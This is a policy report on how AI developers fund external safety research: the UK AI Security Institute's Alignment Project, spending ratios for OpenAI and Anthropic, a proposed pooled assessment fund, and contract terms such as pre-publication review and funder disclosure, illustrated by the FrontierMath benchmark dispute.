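The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, administers the Alignment Project. It launched the project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and public research funders in Britain and Canada. As part of its support, AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

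In February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and several others joined the fund, raising its total to £27 million. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7 percent of applications, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The average award would be about £450,000, including credits.

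The winners include many people from outside computer science. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training method whose results researchers could predict. Neither project seems likely to improve a commercial chatbot within a year, so a company might not have funded either from its own research budget.

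#### How AISI chose the projects

AISI's researchers first judged short proposals on relevance, feasibility, originality, usefulness and the strength of the team. The original timetable allowed one week for this. With 800 applications, meeting it would have meant assessing more than 100 a day, so either the reviews were brief or AISI took longer than planned.

Each shortlisted team then worked with a "research sponsor" from AISI for several weeks to improve its proposal and budget. Sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the finished applications, because they might have favored teams they had helped. The panel made recommendations, and a selection board decided.

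The steps up to this point closely match the ideal of a pooled fund. But under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder could also review and score applications by its own criteria, and the final decisions would take those reviews into account. The guidance doesn't specify how much weight a funder's score carries. A company can't choose the grantees alone, but its review could help or hurt a proposal.

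The Alignment Project's money is not all held in a single fund. The Canadian research institute Amii (2026) reports that four Canadian researchers received their funding through a program run by CIFAR, a Canadian research organization in the project's coalition. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that a grantee's institution signs its agreement with "the funder(s)", and that some funders accept for-profit companies while others may not. The Alignment Project is therefore partly a shared application process, through which funders with different rules find projects to support. Applicants can reach many funders with one form, but this arrangement protects them less than a true pool would, because researchers may know whose money they depend on if a particular company pays for their project.

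AISI could clear up much of this by publishing which funder paid for each of the 60 projects and whether any company scored the applications.

#### OpenAI's share

OpenAI gave $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million. How large a share that is depends on the comparison:

| Compared with | Total | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|
| The whole fund | £27 million | 21% |
| The fund without £5 million of AWS credits | £22 million | 25% |
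| The money added after the launch | £12 million | 47% |

The second row assumes that the £27 million includes the AWS credits at their full value. OpenAI is a major contributor by any of these measures, but the fund would have survived without it. At the average award, OpenAI's money pays for about 12 of the 60 projects.

OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process", but would let AISI fund more projects that reviewers had already vetted. AISI published its research topics in July 2025, and shortlisted teams had to submit full applications by mid-October. OpenAI's contribution became public four months later, so OpenAI is unlikely to have shaped the topics or the shortlist.

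OpenAI's statement does not rule out that the company scored applications, because the existing process already allowed funders to do so. There is no evidence that it did, and it had little need to, since a long list of vetted projects was waiting for money.

#### Influence by other routes

Companies can also influence a fund through its advisers. Seven experts guide the Alignment Project's direction and research focus. The government lists one of them, Zico Kolter, as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* points out that he is also on OpenAI's board. He was both an adviser to the project and an OpenAI board member before OpenAI joined the coalition. Another adviser, Sydney Levine, is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind.

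Some possible conflicts of interest don't involve companies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the advisers, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 grants. AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of review, and there is no evidence that Bengio had a say in the award. The field is so small that a fund would struggle to find qualified advisers if it excluded everyone with a connection to an applicant or a developer, but it can still publish which advisers recused themselves from which decisions.

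AISI can't test the companies' unreleased models without their cooperation. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, described reports that AISI would not get to test new models from the two companies. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. A month later, Britain announced a £100 million laboratory for AI and biosecurity, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in credits and model access but no cash (Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). An official deciding whether to fund a study that would anger OpenAI might also think about AISI's access to the company's next model, though none of this shows that AISI favors the companies when it awards grants.

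Still, AISI is better placed than the Frontier Model Forum to resist such pressure, because AISI answers to elected ministers and has its own public budget.

#### The missing second round

When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the 60 projects, it said that applications for a second round would open in summer 2026. But by August 2026, AISI had posted a notice on *The Alignment Project* saying that applications were closed and a similar program was unlikely that year. It expected to offer other academic grants instead. By early December, there was no sign that the second round had opened.

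AISI gave no reason in the notice. One possibility is that it lost the people who ran the fund. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, left in 2026 to start a nonprofit called Resolution with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of AISI's alignment team, which had managed the Alignment Project. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving cited family reasons for the move and praised the institute. The contributors may also have been unwilling to pay for a second round, or AISI may have wanted to see results from the first.

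Resolution, a new organization, then received $160 million from one philanthropy, Coefficient Giving, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. That is more than four times the total that 16 governments, companies and other funders had raised for the Alignment Project's 60 projects.

The pause matters most to researchers outside the large organizations. A mathematician who heard about the Alignment Project in February and spent the spring preparing a proposal had nowhere to submit it in the summer. Universities are also reluctant to hire permanent staff for a subject whose main fund may open only once.

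### A standing fund for independent assessments

Both funds depended on contributions that donors did not have to repeat. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a more permanent arrangement, in which the leading developers would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay the outside groups that check their models. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spends $19 billion would pay $9.5 million, nearly as much as the entire AI Safety Fund started with, and one that spends $100 billion would pay $50 million.

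Their main worry is that a small assessor will go easy on a company that provides much of its income. They point to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. The firm ignored signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed. Under their plan, an assessor who gave a harsh verdict on one developer's model could still get work from the fund.

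Koivula and Tlaie add several other safeguards:

- Assessors would have to show experience and good security before they could take part.
- The fund would regularly rotate assessors who work with only one company.
- Assessors could report attempted interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

German industry provides some encouraging precedent for companies working together on safety. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect boilers, which grew into the TÜV system that now inspects cars and medical devices. A closer model for research may be the Health Effects Institute, which carmakers and the US government fund to study air pollution.

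The main objection to a common fund is that it could break antitrust law, which limits how far competitors can act together. Large developers that jointly decide who may assess a model could set rules that a smaller rival can't afford to meet. The payments could also reveal business secrets. Anyone who knows that a company paid $25 million at a rate of 0.05 percent can work out that it is spending $50 billion.

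Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Such an administrator could keep payments confidential and write entry rules that don't favor the largest companies. They cite Meridian's management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent, but Meridian had announced the month before they published that it was closing, and the companies' association was taking over the fund. A standing fund would need a rule about who replaces its administrator, or it could end up in the same position.

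The proposal also relies on companies agreeing to pay. A developer that disliked its assessments could leave, and others might follow to avoid paying for scrutiny that a competitor escapes. A law making the contribution compulsory would solve that problem. It would also weaken the antitrust objection, since the companies would no longer be choosing to act together. The law would have to require model access as well, because funding and expertise don't guarantee it. AISI has public money and skilled testers, but by Kelly's account two developers could still withhold their new models from it.

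## How large outside funding is next to internal budgets

Between 2023 and November 2026, the large developers announced roughly $80 million for outside safety research, including some money from partners. OpenAI alone spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025. Outside safety funding is usually about a tenth of a percent of a developer's spending or less, and near or below 1 percent even when counted generously.

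### Adding up the announcements

The table lists programs that fit the definition of outside safety research and have a published funding amount or enough detail to estimate one. It leaves out grants for economics, community groups and general science.

| Program and year | Announced | Form | Whose money | Signs of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, three programs, 2023 | $12M | Mostly cash; $1M in cash or credits | Includes Eric Schmidt's undisclosed share of $10M | Ten public-input teams reported results; some other recipients known |
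| AI Safety Fund, 2023 | Over $10M | Grants | Four developers, Jaan Tallinn and three philanthropies | Over $5M awarded in the second round, plus earlier grants |
| Anthropic fellowships, 2025–26 | $23M–25M (estimate) | About half stipends, half computing | Anthropic | More than 200 people have taken part |
| Google academic awards, 2025 | $1.3M–2.6M (estimate) | Cash | Google | Winners named |
| OpenAI, mental health, 2025 | Up to $2M | Grants | OpenAI | Winners notified; total unconfirmed |
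| OpenAI, three programs, 2026 | $14.5M | Grants | OpenAI | $7.5M went to a fund that has chosen its projects |
| Anthropic, wellbeing, 2026 | $5M | Cash, plus credits or model access | Anthropic | Too early |
| Google DeepMind joint call, 2026 | Up to $10M | Grants | Google DeepMind and several other funders | Too early |

Three of these sums, each about $10 million, include money from partners who haven't published how much they gave. If partners gave half of each, the developers themselves gave about $65 million of the total.

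Developers have committed more than the published total, because several sums are unpublished, including Anthropic's 2024 grants for outside evaluations, the cost of OpenAI's fellowship, and most of the API credits that developers give researchers. They have probably paid out less than that total. Anthropic's fellowships are the best documented payments, since 200 stipends at even the original rate come to about $11 million. For most other programs, outsiders can confirm that a developer chose recipients but not how much it paid them.

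Counting a pooled fund once for each contributor inflates the total. The $10 million AI Safety Fund would become $40 million if each of its four founding companies were credited with the full amount. The £27 million Alignment Project (about $36 million) would become about $145 million if it were counted in full for OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. For that project, the table includes only OpenAI's contribution of $7.5 million. Microsoft and Anthropic haven't published their shares, and the only published figure for Amazon is up to £5 million in computing credits, whose real cost is unknown.

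Credits can distort the total even more. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits and model access to Britain's planned laboratory for AI and biosecurity. At list price that is about $268 million, more than three times everything in the table. But the companies would spend only about $75 million if the laboratory used 70 percent of the credits and computing cost them 40 percent of the list price, as in the earlier example of a $50,000 grant. The table omits this promise because it isn't clear how much of the laboratory's work will be research on the risks of AI, or over how many years it will use the credits.

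### What the companies spend

OpenAI doesn't publish its accounts, but Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, obtained audited ones, which the *Financial Times* verified. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI财务数据*, gives the breakdown:

- Revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, up from $3.7 billion in 2024.
- Total costs of $34 billion, up from $12.48 billion.
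- Research and development of $19.18 billion, of which OpenAI paid $10.59 billion to Microsoft.
- Payments to Microsoft of $17.2 billion for all purposes. Microsoft supplies much of OpenAI's computing power, so this is a rough stand-in for its computing bill.

Anthropic had to disclose its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Sacra's *Anthropic* summarizes the results in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Revenue was $4.585 billion in 2025 and $33.242 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Computing and infrastructure cost $18.808 billion in those nine months. This is the closest substitute for research and development spending, which Sacra's summary doesn't separate from other costs, but it is imperfect because it includes the cost of running Claude for paying customers.

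Internal budgets are growing very fast. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026 were almost four times those of the same period in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If a developer's spending grew at that rate while its funding for outside researchers stayed the same, the ratio of outside funding to internal spending would fall by about three quarters in a year.

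Multi-year commitments, whether grants or budgets, don't belong in an annual ratio. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes computing contracts that last as long as 20 years. By November Anthropic's total commitments had reached $895.4 billion, but only $69.8 billion of that falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to Sacra. Dividing a year's grants by the total instead of the amount due that year would make the ratio about 13 times too small.

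### A worked example for OpenAI

A low estimate counts only the funding for outside safety research that OpenAI newly announced in 2025, which was a $2 million call for mental health research. That is 0.01 percent of its $19.18 billion in research and development spending. OpenAI chose the winners in January 2026, so it may not have paid any of the money in 2025.

For a high figure, take the busiest 12 months, from December 2025 to November 2026:

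1. Mental health, teenagers, and the research network on AI and children: $2 million + $5 million + $2 million = $9 million.
2. The Alignment Project: $7.5 million, which brings the total to $16.5 million.
3. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, whose cost is unknown: allow $3.5 million, enough for about 28 people at the cost of an Anthropic fellow. The total is now $20 million.
4. $20 million ÷ $19.18 billion = 0.10 percent.

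OpenAI spent about $2.2 million an hour on research and development in 2025, so $20 million in grants equals about nine hours of that spending. This comparison probably overstates the grants' relative size, because most of them date from 2026 and the budget is from 2025, when the company was smaller.

Much of the research budget pays for computing, and most outside researchers don't train large models, so a fairer comparison might leave out the $10.59 billion that went to Microsoft. The high figure then rises to only 0.23 percent.

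The ratio was similar in 2024, when OpenAI was due to pay out the Superalignment Fast Grants. The full $10 million would have been 0.08 percent of OpenAI's total costs that year. If Schmidt paid half, OpenAI's share would have been 0.04 percent.

#### Counting the OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in AI Resilience grants in 2026. Adding all of it to the high figure gives $150 million, or 0.8 percent of the company's research and development spending. But only two of the program's four areas, model safety and young people, clearly count. If the four areas get equal amounts, including only those two lowers the ratio to about 0.4 percent.

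Counting the foundation's $25 billion commitment would give a ratio of 130 percent, but that figure is meaningless because the money has no timetable and much of it is for curing diseases. The $40.5 million the foundation awarded in December 2025 doesn't belong in the total either. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) reports that recipients include dance companies and a Pittsburgh youth orchestra, which received $90,000 and proposed to research an app for bookmarking rehearsal recordings.

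### A worked example for Anthropic

Anthropic hasn't published how many fellows it had in each year, so using the whole period from January 2025 to September 2026 is safer. That requires a figure for computing costs in all of 2025. Sacra gives $4.381 billion for the first nine months. For the last quarter, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in a little under 70 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. Revenue that quarter was about $2.04 billion, so computing cost roughly $3 billion. That brings computing costs for the 21 months to about $26.2 billion, compared with $37.8 billion in revenue.

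The low figure is the $11 million in fellows' stipends, the part that Anthropic has most clearly paid. It comes to 0.04 percent of computing costs.

The high figure includes up to $25 million for the fellowships, counting computing, and $5 million for the wellbeing grants. Anthropic's share of the Alignment Project is unknown, but the fund started with about £15 million, including up to £5 million of Amazon's credits. The high figure counts all of the other £10 million (about $13 million) as Anthropic's, though its actual share must be smaller because governments and a philanthropy also contributed. The total is $43 million, or 0.16 percent of computing costs.

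Anthropic's unpublished grants and credits could raise the ratio. But to reach 1 percent, the company would need to have spent about $260 million on outside safety research over the period, six times the high figure.

#### Counting the Economic Futures Research Fund

Adding the $200 million Economic Futures Research Fund raises the high figure to $243 million, or 0.9 percent of computing costs. The low figure rises to 0.8 percent, about 19 times its previous level. The fund would therefore make up most of either total, even though it covers jobs and income and Anthropic gave no payment schedule when it published the research agenda.

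The company's other giving is larger still. Canelakes reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. This spending on policy advocacy nearly equals the high estimate for 21 months of outside safety research. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic also recorded about $2 billion in non-cash charges in the third quarter of 2026 for matching employees' donations. Some of those donations may eventually pay for safety research.

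The table shows the results for both companies. For OpenAI, the last column adds all of the foundation's AI Resilience grants, and for Anthropic, it adds the economic fund.

| Outside safety funding as a share of | Low | High | With the broader program |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research and development | 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 0.01% | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| OpenAI's total costs | 0.006% | 0.06% | 0.4% |
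| OpenAI's revenue | 0.02% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's computing costs | 0.04% | 0.16% | 0.9% |
| Anthropic's revenue | 0.03% | 0.11% | 0.6% |

The two companies' percentages aren't a ranking. They cover different periods, and Anthropic's high figure includes a deliberately excessive guess.

### Google

Google is harder to assess because its parent company, Alphabet, reports research and development for the whole group, which includes phones and self-driving cars. For a rough sense of scale, the safety-related academic awards of 2025 came to up to $2.6 million, or at most 0.17 percent of the $1.5 billion Google spent on DeepMind in 2021. The awards are probably a much smaller share of DeepMind's current budget, because it has since merged with Google's other main AI laboratory. Google DeepMind's part of the 2026 joint call could add several million dollars to Google's outside funding,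 depending on how much the other funders paid.

### The missing figure for internal safety work

The most useful comparison would be between outside safety funding and what each developer spends on its own safety teams, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to have published their internal spending. OpenAI wrote in its Alignment Project announcement that it invests "heavily" in safety research, without giving a sum. Its 2023 pledge to the Superalignment team was for a share of computing power, with no dollar amount. Anthropic lists safety research among the activities it keeps inside the company, but its announcement doesn't include a spending figure.

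Without a figure for OpenAI's internal safety spending, the relative size of its outside funding is uncertain. If OpenAI devoted 1 percent of its 2025 research and development spending to safety, it spent $192 million, and $20 million in outside funding would be about a tenth of that. If it devoted 5 percent, the outside funding would be about a fiftieth of internal safety spending.

A company that published a figure would also need to define safety spending. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, but it is also part of making a product that businesses will buy. By including all such training, a company could multiply its reported safety budget without doing any more work.

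### Small for a developer, large for the field

OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, enough for about 12 projects, equaled about three and a half hours of its spending on research and development. The smallest projects typically receive £50,000, which OpenAI spends on research in less than two minutes. A developer could double or end its outside grants with almost no effect on its own finances, but the decision could determine whether a mathematician whose salary depends on one of those projects stays in the field.

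Even so, developers probably supply a minority of the field's money. Stan reports that Coefficient Giving granted $160 million to Resolution and $36 million to Redwood Research. These grants total $196 million, more than twice the $80 million that developers and their partners announced over four years. If the two grants were the only other funding, the $80 million would be 29 percent of the total. Other philanthropic and government grants would lower that share, while developers' unpublished spending would raise it.

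Funding for safety research is difficult to count completely because it is often included in larger totals. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to Pollard, but that includes global health and animal welfare. Government totals for AI research also cover more than safety. Governments' clearest contributions to safety are narrower, such as Britain's £100 million for the biosecurity laboratory and the public money in the Alignment Project.

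Philanthropic money is also hard to separate from developer money. Sacra reports that Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and that Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part. According to Pollard, Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, later moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally. Their grants don't come from Anthropic's budget, but the money available for future grants may well rise and fall with the company's value.

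Donations from newly rich AI employees and founders could soon be much larger than both sources. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. Anthropic has now done so. If donors gave 1 percent of that $40 billion to safety research, the field would receive $400 million a year, five times what the developers and their partners announced between 2023 and 2026.

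Much of that wealth is still in shares whose price changes daily. *TechCrunch* valued Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, its employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts at $156 billion when the stock traded around $95. Canelakes calculated that the same shares were worth about $144 billion two trading days later, when the price was $87.64. The $12 billion drop was about 150 times the total outside safety funding in the first table.

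## Contract terms and what they let the funder control

A developer's control over a study comes from the terms of the funding, so a $50,000 contract can give it more control than a $5 million gift. Developers keep most of these agreements private. The most detailed public wording is in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which reproduces parts of the company's contracts with outsiders who test its models before release. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the agreements behind the Stanford, Oxford and METR studies of Claude conversations. Both companies also publish rules for some of their grants and credits.

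OpenAI's excerpts come from testing contracts, in which the researcher is a "supplier". A professor who receives an unrestricted gift shouldn't have to sign anything like them. But similar clauses can appear in a sponsored research agreement, and researchers may not notice how much these clauses matter until a study goes badly for the company.

### Topic and deliverables

A contract for a defined project has to specify what the researchers will study and what they will hand over. OpenAI's grants for research on teenagers suggest what a developer might ask for. OpenAI scores proposals partly on how well they complement its internal research agenda, and it may prefer studies that involve ChatGPT. Grantees' interim update has to cover early findings "where appropriate".

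These are reasonable things to want, but they can become restrictive as contractual duties. Suppose a team promises to test whether parental controls reduce late-night use of ChatGPT, then finds that teenagers switch to another company's chatbot. The team would probably want to study their use of that chatbot, but if changing the plan requires approval from OpenAI, as the funder, OpenAI could refuse.

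A better clause fixes the general question and the budget but lets researchers change their methods or pursue an unexpected result without the funder's permission, as long as they inform the funder.

### Ownership of results

OpenAI's testing contracts let testers use their work for noncommercial research and teaching. Testers either keep this right or get it back from OpenAI through a license, in which case they don't own the work. Because the right excludes commercial use, an evaluator couldn't rely on it to sell the same test to another company.

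Whoever owns a test or dataset can usually decide who else uses it. A developer that owns a good safety test could keep it from competitors, or leave it unused if its own models score badly. Researchers can avoid this by keeping ownership of what they make and giving the funder a non-exclusive license, which lets the company use the work without stopping others from using it. Anthropic's wellbeing grants go further by requiring recipients to release their evaluations as open source.

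### Pre-publication review

OpenAI's testers must submit anything they want to publish and get the company's written approval first. OpenAI says it reviews them for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause it published doesn't limit the review to those grounds or set a deadline for a reply. A company with such a right could, without ever refusing permission, delay a paper until interest in the model has faded, or hint that softer wording would speed up approval. Tobacco companies' control over publication is the best-known warning of where such rights can lead.

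In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Lawyers might reasonably check such a post for trade secrets, but communications staff also work to protect the company's reputation, which is a worse reason to edit a safety evaluation.

There is some evidence that OpenAI has used its right of approval sparingly. Sato, who co-wrote METR's report on GPT-5, later listed what METR had redacted: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of this affected the report's conclusions or tone. But outsiders see only the reports that OpenAI approved, so they can't tell whether it has blocked others.

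Another of OpenAI's excerpts gives researchers a partial way around the approval requirement. It exempts noncommercial research results from confidentiality if they come from a publicly available version of the technology. A tester who found a fault before release could therefore repeat the test afterwards and publish the new result, but only if the fault was still there and the tester could find it without special access. Testers whose contracts contain the stricter clause, which requires approval for any publication, may not have this option.

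Anthropic's agreements for the Claude studies were narrower. The company could review the work on four grounds:

- The privacy of its users.
- Information that could help people violate its usage policies.
- Its own confidential information.
- The accuracy of the research.

Accuracy is the easiest of these to abuse, because a company that dislikes a finding can nearly always dispute the method. In this case, Anthropic asked the teams to correct some descriptions of its software and left the conclusions to them.

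METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had even stronger terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could redact non-public information about themselves, but they had no right to approve the report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy.

A clause that protects the researchers would give the funder a fixed period to comment, such as 30 days, and let it remove only specific kinds of secret. If the funder didn't reply in time, the researchers could publish. They should be free to tell readers that material was removed and, in general terms, what it was.

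### Confidentiality

Some secrecy is necessary because a leaked jailbreak or trade secret can do real damage. But OpenAI's contract excerpts define confidential information much more broadly, to include the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement itself. A tester who signed this couldn't freely show readers the clause that restricted the report. OpenAI has since published some of the wording, which helps, but readers still can't see the whole contract for a particular evaluation.

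In one excerpt, the confidentiality obligation ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain secret. OpenAI warned that projects in its 2023 Red Teaming Network, a pool of paid outside experts, often came with nondisclosure agreements or could stay confidential indefinitely.

Confidentiality can also affect what researchers say outside their papers. METR tells its staff to use only public information when they comment on AI companies. It also tells them to avoid sweeping statements outside official communications, such as saying that no lab is close to being able to do a certain task. METR wrote these rules itself, and they are a sensible way to prevent accidental leaks. But they also limit what some of the people who know most about unreleased models can say about them.

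Researchers can ask the company to mark its secrets in writing and agree on an expiry date. They should also exclude their findings and the contract itself from the definition of confidential information, and keep the right to report a serious danger to a regulator.

### Disclosure of the funder: the FrontierMath case

When a developer funds research anonymously, readers and people deciding whether to contribute to the work can't take the funder's interests into account. The developer may have a harmless reason to stay anonymous, such as hiding its product plans.

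This went wrong with FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. FrontierMath measures ability rather than safety, but a developer could commission a test of dangerous abilities on the same terms.

The research group Epoch AI introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. OpenAI was paying for the problems, which more than 60 mathematicians had helped create. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but didn't get it until shortly before OpenAI unveiled its o3 model on December 20.

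OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2 percent of the problems in Epoch's math benchmark, while earlier models had solved no more than 2 percent. The public learned of OpenAI's support the same day, from a short acknowledgement in an updated version of Epoch's paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

The acknowledgement didn't say that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, or that it had received many of them, with their solutions, before it announced o3's score. Many contributors helped OpenAI measure its progress without knowing about the arrangement. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most reportedly believed that only Epoch would use them.

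#### The apology

In January 2025, after a contractor complained publicly, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized. Besiroglu said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open, particularly with the mathematicians.

Going by its full statement, Epoch deserves more of the blame, because its contract with OpenAI never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The contract explains why the public didn't hear OpenAI's name, but not why Epoch didn't tell every contributor that an AI company was paying.

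#### Whether the score could be trusted

Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. When Meyer (2025) reported on the dispute in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, OpenAI had not yet answered a question about whether it used the problems to train o3. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and wanted OpenAI to disclose any direct or indirect use of the material. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it without running its own test.

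There is no evidence here that OpenAI broke its promise. But a verbal promise is weak protection, because outsiders can hardly check it and it leaves too much undefined. For example, a company could test 20 versions of a model on the problems and keep the one that scores best, which would somewhat inflate its score without any training on the problems.

Epoch's remedy was a hold-out set of 50 problems, set aside for checking models independently. OpenAI would own the problems and receive the questions but not the solutions. Besiroglu's apology referred to a hold-out set as if it already existed, while Glazer and Epoch's statement described it as unfinished. Epoch therefore couldn't have used the finished set to check o3's score at the launch.

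The set can reveal a score that is mostly false. If its problems are as hard as the rest, a model that really solves 25 percent should get 12 or 13 of the 50 right, while one that solves 2 percent should get about one. The set is much worse for detecting a small exaggeration, because a model with a true rate of 25 percent could easily score anywhere from about 13 to 37 percent on 50 problems by chance alone.

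Ownership also gave OpenAI an advantage that the hold-out set doesn't remove. Unlike its competitors, OpenAI can run the problems whenever it wants to test a new idea. Epoch can test any company's model on FrontierMath and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

#### What Epoch changed

Epoch contacted the mathematicians individually to answer their questions. It also promised that future contributors could learn about industry funding and data access before taking part, and that it would disclose both publicly without being asked. It kept working with OpenAI, which commissioned another set of harder problems.

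A simple contract term letting recipients name the funder to participants and the public from the first day would have prevented much of the trouble. Anthropic's wellbeing grants already require recipients to disclose who paid for their work.

### Access to data

FrontierMath's funder had access to material that outsiders thought was private. A funder can also limit research by deciding which of its own data researchers may see.

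In the Claude studies, Anthropic made the final decision about what to share. It removed or altered a small fraction of categories, and it dropped all results for one question in the Oxford study because it strongly suspected the question was badly worded. That may well have been right, but the Oxford researchers couldn't check for themselves.

Other researchers can use the published data to check the teams' analysis, but they can't check Anthropic's decisions about what to leave out. A stronger agreement would let an independent person look at the withheld material when the teams and Anthropic disagree. It would also keep the data available long enough for the teams to respond to a journal's reviewers, who may ask for new analysis a year later.

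Funders sometimes want data about the researchers themselves. Anthropic requires recipients of credits from its AI for Science program to take part in surveys and interviews, and it may study the transcripts. Those credits are for science in general, but a safety researcher who accepted the same term could tell the company about a fault in its model long before the paper was ready. It would help to agree in advance that the surveys and interviews won't cover unpublished results.

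### Criticism and work for rivals

A non-disparagement clause stops a researcher from criticizing the company, sometimes even when the criticism is true. It could allow a paper to be published but prevent its author from telling a journalist or a parliamentary committee why the findings are alarming. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published contain no such clause, although the rest of those contracts might. Anthropic's partners are allowed to publish findings that are inconvenient for the company, but this doesn't necessarily protect someone who criticizes it in an interview. Researchers can ask for an explicit right to comment on the funder and its products.

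They should also look for publicity clauses. The AI for Science rules let Anthropic use recipients' names and photographs in advertising forever, without asking again. A recipient who later became a critic of the company could still appear in its promotional material.

Removing these clauses won't make researchers completely frank. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with companies and that this affected some decisions in its 2026 assessment. In a few cases, it left out unflattering claims that it judged neither solid enough nor particularly relevant.

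A ban on work for rivals would be especially harmful because few people can do this kind of testing. If one developer signed exclusive contracts with the three best biosecurity evaluators, every other developer's models would get weaker scrutiny. Researchers would also find it harder to compare companies, and those comparisons are often what governments and customers most want.

Neither OpenAI's excerpts nor Anthropic's account of its agreements mentions a ban on working with competitors. OpenAI told members of its Red Teaming Network that joining wouldn't restrict them from pursuing other opportunities, and METR assessed four competing developers at once. A confidentiality clause can protect a company's legitimate interest in keeping its secrets from competitors without limiting where someone works.

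### Payment in stages

A funder that pays in stages can avoid losing the whole grant if a project never gets going. The risk of this arrangement depends on who decides whether the researchers have earned the next payment.

A company might agree to give a laboratory $600,000 in three equal payments, with the last one covering two researchers' salaries. If the company had to "accept" an interim report before releasing that last payment, and the early results looked bad for the company, the team would have a strong reason to describe them vaguely, even if nobody had asked it to.

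OpenAI offers all its outside testers payment or credits, which some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results of an assessment. This guarantee is important, but testers may still worry about getting the next contract. OpenAI's teen grants require an interim update, but the announcement doesn't link it to a payment. Researchers are safest when each payment depends on a date or on something anyone can verify, such as ethics approval or the recruitment of the 300th participant.

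### Termination

A company that can end a study at any time has considerable influence over it, even without a right to edit the paper. Under the AI for Science rules, Anthropic may cancel or change the program at its sole discretion, and recipients agree not to make claims against it for doing so. The rules also limit Anthropic's total liability to the value of the credits or $1,000, whichever is less. A laboratory that lost $50,000 in credits halfway through a project would therefore have almost no remedy.

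In METR's 2026 pilot assessment, companies could withdraw without public notice at any point before they approved the release of their non-public information.

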